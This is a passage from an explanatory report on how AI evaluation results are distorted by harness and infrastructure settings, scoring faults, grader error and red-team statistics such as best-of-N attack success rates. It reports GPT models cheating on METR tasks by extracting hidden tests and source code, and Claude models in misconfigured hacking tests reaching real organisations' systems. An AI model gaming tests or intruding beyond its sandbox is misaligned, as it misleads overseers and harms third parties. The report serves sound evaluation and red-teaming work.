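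Averaging over several runs makes a score more stable. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes a tool that scores the safety of models from 0 to 100. For safe models, the score from a single run typically differed from the ten-run score by 8.3 points, and the score from nine runs differed by 0.9 points. The second figure somewhat understates the error, because the nine runs were among the ten used for comparison. Comparing them with ten new runs would be a stricter test.

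### The computing infrastructure

In a coding test, the model writes and runs programs on a computer that the evaluator provides, and that computer's resources can affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment that ran one Claude model with one harness on the tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and varied only the computing resources. The score was 6 points higher with no resource limit than with the strictest limit.

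Anthropic started the experiment because its scores did not match the official leaderboard and up to 6 percent of its tasks were crashing, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model. The benchmark specifies how much memory and processing power each task should have. Anthropic's system shut a task down if it exceeded that amount even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed tasks to exceed it briefly.

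Increasing resources to three times the specified amount reduced crashes from 5.8 to 2.1 percent of tasks but hardly changed the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only another 1.6 points. The test had become easier because the model could now use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software libraries.

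The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on coding leaderboards until the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. This seems sensible, though 3 points is a rule of thumb from one company's experiments, mostly on a single benchmark.

Infrastructure trouble can also change which tasks count toward a score. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated its models o3 and o4-mini. A model that solved 334 of those 477 problems would score 70 percent. Its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8 percent, if it failed all 23 missing problems, to 71.4 percent, if it solved them all. The missing problems may well be unusual, since something about them made them hard to run.

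### Matching the set-up to the claim

None of these settings is correct for every purpose. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) proposes that evaluators first decide what they want to claim and then choose the set-up that can support it. It covers three kinds of claim. The table's last column adds what each kind of result does not establish.

| Claim | Set-up that OpenAI recommends | What remains open |
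|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation: the system can do tasks of this type. | The strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | Whether it is better than a system that had a weaker set-up |
| Controlled comparison: system A does better than system B. | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses | How well either system could do at its best |
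| Safeguard robustness: the safeguards withstand a given kind of attacker. | The strongest credible attack by that attacker, within a defined budget | Whether they withstand someone with more skill or time |

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how a run can support one claim and not another. The run that scored 99.9 percent is good evidence that Astra can solve nearly all of the benchmark's games when it has the memory features its developer designed for it. OpenAI used the figure this way when it announced that the model had reached the top of the benchmark's scale.

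But Astra's 99.9 percent also circulated in comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier score of 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the older model's score came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. An unknown part of the 92-point gap is due to the harness, so the run can't support a comparison of the two models. OpenAI's figure of 38.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol isn't comparable either, because it comes from the public games, while Astra's score comes from a semi-private set.

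The run in which Astra scored 62.7 percent is the right one for comparing the two models, because both used the same harness. Astra leads by 54.9 points in that run. However, the run is poor evidence that Astra can't solve more than about two thirds of the benchmark, and Astra's result with the other harness shows that it can. Neither run tests safeguards.

OpenAI wrote this scheme and also makes models that evaluators test, so some of its advice serves its own interests. It asks outside evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own coding product, and it gives them guidance on getting the best performance. This is likely to raise OpenAI's scores in a public ranking. But OpenAI also recommends strong elicitation in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a higher score can bring more restrictions and delay a release. AISI, a government body,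 also wants evaluators to measure performance at large budgets. The scheme therefore doesn't look like just a way to get higher scores, but an evaluator should still decide independently which harness is strongest.

OpenAI says the scheme does not settle how to test a model's tendencies, such as whether it deceives its users. A harness that lets a model work longer may also give it more opportunities to misbehave, so it isn't obvious which set-up would be fair.

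### Why a low score is often only a lower bound

If a model completes a task without cheating, it can do the task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have run out of tokens, lost track of its earlier work or not had a tool it needed. A low score therefore shows the minimum the model can do, and evaluators can treat it as the maximum only if they have ruled out these other explanations.

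AISI's tests of hacking skills show how much the token budget can change a result. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For the leading models, the estimate was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. If a developer had promised to add safeguards once a model's horizon reached 8 hours, an evaluator using the smaller budget would report that the model was far below the threshold, although the model had already crossed it.

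A fixed token budget mostly hides success on the hardest tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows with the time a person would take to do the task, so models are most likely to run out of tokens on the longest tasks. The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator with a limit of 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete it.

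A small token budget can also make progress look slower, because newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60 percent steeper when AISI estimated it with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million.

Evaluators can check whether the budget limits the score by raising the budget step by step and plotting the score. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI said it expected further gains beyond that limit.

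A flat curve is better evidence of a ceiling, but it isn't proof. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a score may stop rising because of a time limit, a cap on the number of steps or poor handling of long conversations. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, Astra reached only 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, even at the highest reasoning setting, and an evaluator who had varied only that setting might have taken the score for Astra's limit. Evaluators can therefore say that a model failed with every method they tried, and describe those methods, but they can seldom say that it is unable to do the task.

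Strong elicitation can mislead in the opposite direction if readers mistake the result for everyday performance. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of a model's answers was right. When they counted only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback, which is closer to normal use, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

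### Tests that left the internet connected

The settings discussed so far are choices an evaluator could defend, but sometimes a run does not follow the evaluator's own protocol. Shi and colleagues found a small example in their software for running GAIA2, a benchmark with simulated events. In all four tasks that reached human review, the software never triggered the events that the grader was waiting for, so every attempt timed out, whatever the model did.

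A more serious failure came to light in the summer of 2026. Anthropic had been testing Claude models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The exercises were supposed to run in a simulation without internet access, and the prompt described the environment that way. But a misconfiguration had connected the simulation to the open internet, Anthropic reported, and models reached the real systems of three organisations.

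*Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Irregular, an Israeli company that hosted the tests, had left the internet connection live after a misunderstanding with Anthropic. In EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the company had not configured the isolation controls for the tests and that it corrected this on the day it learned of the problem.

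Other developers used the same supplier. According to a Chinese news report, OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar cases in early August, and Irregular told CNBC that they came from the same fault in the test environment (凤凰网科技's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026)). Google confirmed a case of its own on 18 September. Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies*, a newsletter article, attributes all four developers' cases to Irregular's tests. If so, one set-up error affected evaluations at four of the largest AI developers, and agreement between their results would not have ruled it out.

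Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access and found that models had reached real systems in six of them. That count includes only intrusions. Any run with a live connection departed from the protocol, even if the model did no harm, because the model could have looked up solutions or downloaded tools that the exercise was supposed to exclude. In a test by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent after Cursor restricted internet access and sealed the record of past code changes. Hacking scores from the affected runs may therefore not be comparable with scores from isolated ones.

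The known incidents went back to April, according to Tech Trenches, but Anthropic did not begin the transcript review that uncovered them until 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. The error lasted so long partly because the prompt described the protocol correctly, so anyone who read only the prompt would have thought the model was offline. A harness could check the connection by trying to reach an outside address before each run, and block the test if it gets a reply.

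## How scoring fails without showing in the score

After a run, a program usually extracts each answer from the outputs, a grader marks it, and a statistical model may then combine the marks into an estimate. A fault at any of these stages can produce a score that looks ordinary.

### Faults in one team's scoring code

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, recorded the faults in their own scoring code. The same three researchers wrote *SafetyRepro*. This time they wanted to know whether five safety benchmarks respond to the right things, so they edited the questions and watched how the scores changed. Some edits changed only the format or the wording. Others changed the property that the benchmark is about, for instance by making a toxic sentence harmless. They then calculated a ratio:

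ratio = change after edits to the property / change after edits to format or wording

The ratio's denominator is the larger of the format and wording changes, or 0.01 if both are smaller than that. A ratio above 1 suggests that scores on the benchmark depend more on its subject than on how the questions are presented. Li and colleagues tested two small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on 200 items from each benchmark, for ten combinations of model and benchmark. After they fixed their code, the verdict changed for seven of the ten.

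They sort the faults into five classes. The first is an edit that never reaches the scorer. One edit was supposed to change the labels of the answer options, but the code that built the prompts ignored it. The team fixed that code, but a newer scorer built its own prompts in a separate file that still had the fault. A check against the original file suggested that only 0.2 percent of the format edits to TruthfulQA had no effect. In the prompts the scorer used, the figure was 100 percent. The model was answering the same question twice, so its unchanged answers would have looked like robustness.

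The second class of fault came from extracting the answers. Qwen answered TruthfulQA in free text, and a text-matching rule searched each reply for the chosen option. The rule extracted an answer from only 44 percent of the replies and marked the rest wrong, so Qwen could not have scored above 44 percent even if all its answers were correct. Format edits also changed how Qwen phrased its replies, which changed how many answers the rule could extract.

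In the third class, the scorer departs from the benchmark's own procedure. Each CrowS-Pairs item has two sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The scoring code treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so Li and colleagues read Mistral's score of 0.99, which looked like near-perfect fairness, as maximal stereotyping. The score may also partly reflect the order of the sentences, because the stereotyped one was always listed first and some models favour the first option. Mistral scored 0.67 with the benchmark's own method, which compares the probabilities of the two sentences.

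In a similar fault, the software listed the correct answers first on TruthfulQA, which gave Qwen a perfect score. When the team shuffled the options and switched to a version with one correct answer per question, Qwen scored 0.485.

Li and colleagues introduced another scorer fault while repairing the label edit. Their new scorer for ToxiGen compared how likely the model was to begin its answer with "toxic" or "non-toxic", but it requested only the 50 most likely tokens. Usually neither word was among them, so the scorer gave both a probability of zero and fell back on the more common class. As a result, edits to format and wording did not change the score at all. They found the fault only when they looked at the probabilities for individual items.

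The fourth class concerns error bars. To estimate the uncertainty of the ratio, the code repeatedly drew random samples of items, but it drew each original question separately from its edited versions instead of keeping them together. For a Llama model that the team later dropped, this produced an interval 26.4 wide around a ratio of about 9.5. The evidence for this class is the weakest of the five because the team has no before-and-after comparison on the same data.

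The fifth class is a correct number that readers misinterpret. When edits to BBQ swapped one demographic group for another, Qwen's score did not change, which gives a ratio of zero. A zero would be a bad sign on most of the benchmarks, but BBQ is designed so that a fair model gives the same answer for both groups. The zero doesn't prove that Qwen is fair either, because it got 34 percent of these three-option questions right, about what guessing would achieve.

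The repaired results may still contain a fault. On TruthfulQA, edits that reversed the meaning of a question changed the score on every item for both models, which had answered about half the questions correctly before the edits. If the scoring was correct, each model must have switched from right to wrong on about half the questions and from wrong to right on the rest. A simpler explanation is that the models kept giving the same answers while the answer key was reversed. Li and colleagues had removed one such reversal during their repairs, and they warn that an undiscovered scoring fault can produce a high ratio.

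### Six checks and a log of faults

Li and colleagues propose that an audit of this kind should pass six checks before anyone relies on its verdict.

| Check | Condition | Status in their own code |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer receives the edits | Fewer than 20 percent of edits leave the scorer's prompt unchanged, and any text-matching rule reads at least 95 percent of answers. | Partly in place |
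| The model does better than guessing | The score on unedited items is at least two standard errors above a trivial baseline. | In place |
| The ratio has a usable denominator | Edits to format or wording change the score by at least 0.02. | In place |
| The error bars keep pairs together | Each resample keeps an item with its edited versions. | In place |
| The report names the type of benchmark | Readers learn whether a good model should change its answer when the property changes. | Proposed |
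| Repairs come with tests | The team inspects individual scorer outputs after each repair and adds a test that fails on the old code. | Proposed |

None of the ten combinations could pass all six checks, because the last two were not yet in place. Two combinations failed a numerical check. Three were ineligible because the edits did not suit the scorer or the benchmark, and three depended on graders that nobody had validated. The remaining two, both on TruthfulQA, passed the four checks that were in place, but Li and colleagues call them only exploratory. These two also gave the suspicious result on every item, so passing the checks does not guarantee that the scorer works.

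The team also wants auditors to publish a log of the faults they find. Each entry has eight fields:

1. an identifier and the class of fault
2. the date and the way someone found it
3. the models and benchmarks affected
4. how the fault appeared in the reported numbers
5. whether it was there from the start or came in with a repair
6. the fix, with a test that fails on the old code
7. the main result before and after the fix
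8. whether the fault is fixed, disclosed but unfixed, or out of scope

Li and colleagues consider a log entry impossible to audit if it lacks the fourth or seventh field, because readers can't tell what the wrong number was or how much the correction changed it. The rule is sensible, but the log in their own paper shortens both fields. They plan to release the full version later with their code and data, so outsiders can't yet check most of the corrections.

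The researchers present the work as a single case study and make no claim about how common these faults are. It covers two small models, one prompt template and only the faults the team happened to find. The thresholds are practical choices. With 200 items, for example, random error alone could change a score by much more than the 0.02 that the third check requires. But the study shows that all five classes of fault occur in practice, in code written by people who were looking for them.

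### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Even when the code works as intended, the grader can misjudge replies. Two numbers describe how often. For a grader that looks for harmful replies, sensitivity is the share of truly harmful replies that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it correctly leaves alone. The rate it reports mixes correct flags with false ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

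Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists also use when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader flags 8 percent of a system's replies as harmful, and a validation study found that it flags 90 percent of harmful replies (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95 percent of harmless ones (its specificity). The true rate of harmful replies is then (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5 percent. In 1,000 replies, the grader would flag about 32 of the 35 harmful ones and 48 of the 965 harmless ones, so most of its flags would be wrong despite its high specificity.

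If the specificity is 0.92 instead, the top of the fraction is 0.08 + 0.92 − 1 = 0, so the true rate is also 0 and all 80 flags would be false alarms. The observed rate is 8 percent in both cases, but a three-point drop in specificity changes the conclusion from a real problem to no problem.

Such a drop can easily happen when the grader scores replies unlike those in its validation study. Suppose the study used plainly harmful requests and everyday questions, and the evaluator now tests a bank's assistant that explains common frauds so customers can avoid them. The grader may mark some of these explanations as help with fraud. If its specificity falls to 0.92 but the evaluator still uses 0.95, the report will give a corrected rate of 3.5 percent for an assistant that produced nothing harmful, and the correction will make this wrong result look more careful.

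A small validation study leaves similar doubt even if its replies are of the right kind. If the grader was right on 190 of 200 harmless replies, its measured specificity is 0.95, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.92 to 0.98. With sensitivity fixed at 0.90, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 7 percent. Evaluators can narrow this range by having people label a larger random sample of replies from the system under test. The sample needs to include replies the grader did not flag, or evaluators can't measure how many harmful ones it missed.

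Li and colleagues had no such sample for XSTest, which measures needless refusals. Their grader identified refusals by matching ten text patterns, and they never checked how many it missed. If it caught 70 percent of refusals and never counted another response as a refusal, a reported refusal rate of 14 percent would mean a true rate of 20 percent. They were therefore right to label the XSTest grader as unvalidated, even though Qwen's result passed all the numerical checks.

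### How to count a task that the model solved by cheating

A grader can also apply its rule correctly to an answer the model got by cheating. METR, a research non-profit, encountered this problem when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR mainly uses the 50 percent horizon, the task length at which it predicts that a model succeeds half the time, whereas AISI's estimates used the 80 percent horizon.

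METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts.

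| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed without cheating. |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining attempts are representative. |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Cheating shows the same ability as an honest solution. |

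None of these assumptions is safe. Counting shortcuts as failures may make the 11.3-hour estimate too low, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task without one. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding a flaw in the test, which may be a worrying skill but isn't the one the task was meant to measure.

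METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would have no reason to suspect that the test was so inconclusive.

The same problem had come up with GPT-5.4 earlier in the year. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated a time horizon of roughly 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours when human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting the test. OpenAI recommends that reports state which successes the evaluator disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision.

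The lower figure also depends on how well reviewers detect cheating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, which several reviewers then check. A run in which the model cheated still counts as a success if it is never flagged. METR's usual method can therefore overestimate a horizon by missing some cheating. It can also underestimate a horizon by failing a model for cheating on tasks that it could have solved honestly.

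Refusals can distort a score in the other direction, so OpenAI also asks evaluators to report how many tasks they affected.

### A mistake in the statistics after grading

METR also had to correct an error that had nothing to do with grading. To estimate a horizon, it fits a curve that predicts how likely a model is to complete a task of a given length:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

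Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50 percent horizon (the task length at which its probability of success is one half), and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h when β is 1 and a sixteenth of h when β is 0.5.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code used regularisation, a common statistical technique, to penalise steep curves. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, which succeeds on most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to one half at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon is too long. METR (2026) reports that removing the penalty lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. The effect on older models was smaller, so the mistake had also exaggerated the progress from older to recent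 models.

The correction changed no grades. An auditor could have read every transcript, confirmed every grade and still calculated the wrong horizon by using METR's formula as the code implemented it. Finding the error required the analysis code, which METR publishes with its raw data.

The correction led METR to test other choices in its analysis, mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, at about 12 hours. In one test, METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This change only improved the model's record, yet its estimated horizon fell to 9 hours. A few failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the fitted curve. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and fell to a 50% success rate at a shorter task length.

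The choice of tasks mattered even more. When METR left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40 percent, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. METR thinks a handful of tasks on which the model did especially well explain the drop. The drop could also mean that the model had seen the public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorised answers in simple checks.

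The task lengths are uncertain too. METR (2026) measured how long people take for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Correcting for errors in these lengths might lower the leading models' time horizons by about 30 percent, but METR can't rule out any figure from 0 to 60 percent.

Most of these alternatives stay within METR's published confidence intervals, which often range from half the estimate to double it. A 20 percent correction is modest by comparison. But reasonable analysts could use the same runs to place Opus 4.6 on either side of an 8-hour limit, so anyone using a horizon to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold should look at the whole interval.

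### Automated audits of tasks and scoring code

Many benchmarks come with scoring scripts, which can also be faulty. OpenAI's reviews of the SWE-bench family took a lot of human work. In 2026, two research teams tried to automate such reviews by having language models read the tasks and the code.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used models to audit benchmarks by comparing each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and computing environment. One task in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis problems, asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures. The scoring script looked for the drugs' names, so it would have rejected a correct answer. Another task told the model to analyse one data file, but the reference solution used a different one. Nine subject experts had helped check the benchmark before its release.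 Its creators have since confirmed 12 defects found by the audit.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, applied a similar tool to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The tool reported major problems in 25.7 percent of the tasks, ranging from 13.2 percent in mathematics to 42.2 percent in safety and alignment. About half of the problems it reported in safety benchmarks were in the grading, such as unreliable language-model graders or tests that covered too little.

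Both teams measured how often their tools were right. An exact match means the tool identified the same cause as the human experts, and a partial match means it came close.

| Tool and comparison | Known problems found | Findings that people's judgments supported |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, against fixes by the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 | 14 of 21 exactly, 17 with partial matches | 58 percent exactly, 71 percent with partial matches |
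| Wang and colleagues, human review of 56 major findings | Not measured | 73 percent exactly, 91 percent with partial matches |
| Tu and colleagues, best single model against expert corrections to BIXBench (bioinformatics) | 13 of 24 exactly, 19 with partial matches | 39 percent exactly, 68 percent with partial matches |
| Tu and colleagues, five models together on the same corrections | 20 of 24 exactly, 23 with partial matches | Not reported |

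The last column understates the tools' accuracy where it compares them with a list of corrections, because the list may be incomplete. In one BIXBench task, for example, the reference solution dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models noticed this, though the experts had not corrected it. But many findings were of little use. Of the five models' findings, 272 matched no expert correction, and on closer inspection only 24 of these pointed to a strong possible inconsistency. Many were duplicates, and they fell into five groups of problems.

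The 25.7 percent from Wang and colleagues is therefore a rough estimate. If 73 percent of the flagged tasks had a real major problem, the share would be about 19 percent, before counting problems the tool missed. It probably missed quite a few, because this audit read only the task files. On eight benchmarks where the tool could also read recorded runs, the file-only audit found on average only 53 percent of the major problems that the runs revealed. The 73 percent comes from 12 widely used benchmarks and may not hold for the safety benchmarks, just as a grader validated on one kind of reply may fail on another.

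These audits are cheap enough to run before an evaluation. Tu and colleagues paid less than $15 to have all five models check 50 tasks, and sorting through the unmatched findings took under an hour. Both audits examined the benchmarks' own files, but Li and colleagues found most of their faults in code they had written themselves. An evaluator would therefore still have to check any code added to run the benchmark or analyse its results.

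## Applying a red-team protocol to a particular system

Unlike a benchmark, a red-team protocol may be little more than an instruction to make the system cause a particular harm. The evaluator has to decide the remaining details of the test, and the result has no clear meaning unless those details are specified.

### What the protocol has to fix

The airline from the earlier example is worried that a stranger will talk its assistant into revealing another passenger's itinerary. To test for this, the airline's evaluator has to specify five things.

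| What to fix | A possible choice for the airline | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The harm | The assistant reveals a true detail of someone else's booking. | Testers also count rude or odd replies. |
| The adversary's skill and budget | A customer without technical training, who makes up to ten attempts | Readers don't know whose failure the report describes. |
| The safeguards | The website's instructions, message filter and account limits, all switched on | The result describes a system that no customer meets. |
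| The stopping rule | Testers stop at the first success or after the tenth attempt. | Testers continue until they find something, or stop while the result looks good. |
| The rule for counting a success | A person confirms that the detail is real and belongs to another passenger. | Testers count details that the assistant made up. |

OpenAI warns that an evaluator can set the adversary's budget too low or too high. A weak attack supports only a narrow claim about resistance to simple prompting, while an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate how likely or severe the problem is.

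What a result shows also depends on which safeguards were active during the test. According to OpenAI, the non-profit SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5 with the biological content filters switched off. The model consistently recognised high-risk requests and refused detailed practical help. SecureBio did not systematically test jailbreaks. The result is therefore evidence about the model's own refusals, but not about how well the filters work or whether a determined attacker could get past the refusals.

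In separate biology campaigns, expert testers got past the model's own refusals, but a classifier identified the relevant high-priority attacks. If the classifier blocks the reply, such an attack counts as a success only under a protocol that scores what the model writes rather than what the user receives.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) sets a clear stopping rule by limiting the number of strategies an attacker may try and the number of turns per strategy. It counts a success only when the attacker has completed every phase of the harmful task. The result is the probability that this happens within those limits.

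### Why attack success rates often can't be compared

Many studies report attack success rate as the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, rather than the share of attempts that succeeded. This rate grows with the number of attempts per request.

Suppose two firms test the airline's assistant with the same 100 requests. The first firm makes one attempt per request and succeeds on five, so it reports 5 percent. The second makes ten independent attempts per request. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance, the probability of at least one success is:

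1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.599 = 0.401

The second firm therefore reports about 40 percent for the same system. A reader comparing the two reports might conclude that the assistant had become eight times easier to attack.

Readers can't simply use this formula to convert one rate into the other, because it assumes that every request has the same chance of success. When those chances vary, the same 5 percent average can lead to quite different results after ten attempts.

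| Chance of success per attempt | Rate with one attempt | Rate with ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent for every request | 5 percent | 40 percent |
| 10 percent for half the requests, zero for the rest | 5 percent | 33 percent |
| 100 percent for one request in 20, zero for the rest | 5 percent | 5 percent |

With an average success rate of 5 percent, ten independent attempts have at most a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from failed attempts could have a higher chance.

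*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the chance of a successful attack varies between requests and uses this to predict the success rate with more attempts. From 100 attempts per request, its method predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points according to the abstract, or 1.25 according to the introduction. A simpler method was off by 12.04 points. The paper also reports that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another with a single attempt but better with 15, so the ranking of two attacks can depend on the number of attempts.

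Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful.

- **Conceptual coherence:** The two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. Evaluators define each quantity by stating what counts as a success, which harmful goals they are interested in, what resources and information the attacker has, and how they combine several attempts into one result.
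- **Measurement validity:** Each rate must actually measure the quantity it is supposed to measure. The test requests must represent the harmful goals, and the grader must apply the stated definition of success.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of a failure of coherence is a published comparison of two attacks, with success rates of 89 and 31 percent. For each request, the comparison used the reply that scored highest for harm out of 392 for the first attack, but drew only one reply for the second. An attack with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. They liken the published comparison to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

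They also sent a small Llama 2 model 160 requests without any attack, repeating each one 50 times at a high temperature. For 83 percent of the requests, the grader counted at least one reply as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attacks had reached 88 percent on this model with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the number of attempts may explain much of that attack's apparent strength.

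The same 160 requests illustrate a failure of validity. Ten were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one would clearly do so if answered. Grader error can also distort a comparison. In an example the researchers invented, two systems each have a true rate of 50 percent, and the grader judges 80 percent of each system's replies correctly. The measured rates are still 46 and 60 percent, because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each system.

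Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found much larger differences when they tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 requests. One attack succeeded 96.0 percent of the time when they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but only 2.7 percent of the time when a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. In 31 of the 50 replies they looked at, the model had just restated the request instead of answering it.

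The results also depended on each attack's budget, the number of replies it could collect per request. With up to 25 replies, one attack led another, which got a single reply, by 32 points. When both could collect at most five, the first attack trailed by 50 points. Nguyen and colleagues also changed how the first attack searched, so the budget may not explain the whole reversal, and they don't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

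Comparisons between attacks can be unfair even when they use the same requests and the same grader. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that many comparisons standardise both but leave each attack with its original search settings. A shared limit on calls to the target model would make the comparison fairer, though one attack may still use far more computation of its own between calls.

Even with equal limits, the standard success rate counts a success on the first query the same as one on the last query allowed. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes giving less credit to successes that took more queries. This helps rank attacks, but the size of the reduction is a matter of choice. For decisions, the expected cost per success, which OpenAI recommends reporting where possible, is easier to interpret. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 1 percent of the time, a success costs $200 on average.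 That is cheap for a fraudster who expects to earn thousands, even though a 1 percent success rate sounds low.

### What a clean result supports

If testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate *p* may still be above zero. The probability that all attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

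(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 attempts with no successes, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1 percent. That may still be a lot for a popular service, since a 1 percent success rate would mean 10,000 successes in a million attempts.

The bound applies only to attacks like those in the sample. If all 300 attempts were blunt requests in English, the result gives no upper limit on the success rate of a different kind of attack.

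In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a Llama 2 model gave no successful reply when they sent it each of the 50 plain requests once, which gives an upper bound of 5.8 percent on the success rate for single attempts. When they sent each request 100 times, the stricter grader counted at least one success for half of the requests. The two results are compatible, because a small chance per attempt adds up over 100 attempts. Some of the replies were incoherent or off-topic, so 50 percent may be too high.

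Similar requests provide less information than independent ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a standard correction:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of similar requests in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If the 300 requests are ten variants each of 30 templates and ρ is 0.1, the effective number of requests is about 158, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1.9 percent. Kaur calls this an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the groups for the final report.

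Evaluators also need to report how many times they ran the test. If the true attack success rate is 1 percent, a run of 300 attempts has a 4.9 percent chance of recording no successes. A developer who runs the test 20 times, making trivial changes between runs, has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one such run. Publishing only that run would make the bound on the success rate meaningless.

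When some attacks succeed, readers need to know what the evaluator counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which found a harmful response for 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five replies per prompt, 1,640 in total, but did not report how many of those were harmful. The 95 percent interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33 to 3.09 percent. Users receive individual replies, but readers cannot calculate the rate of harmful replies from the published figures.

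### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the assumption

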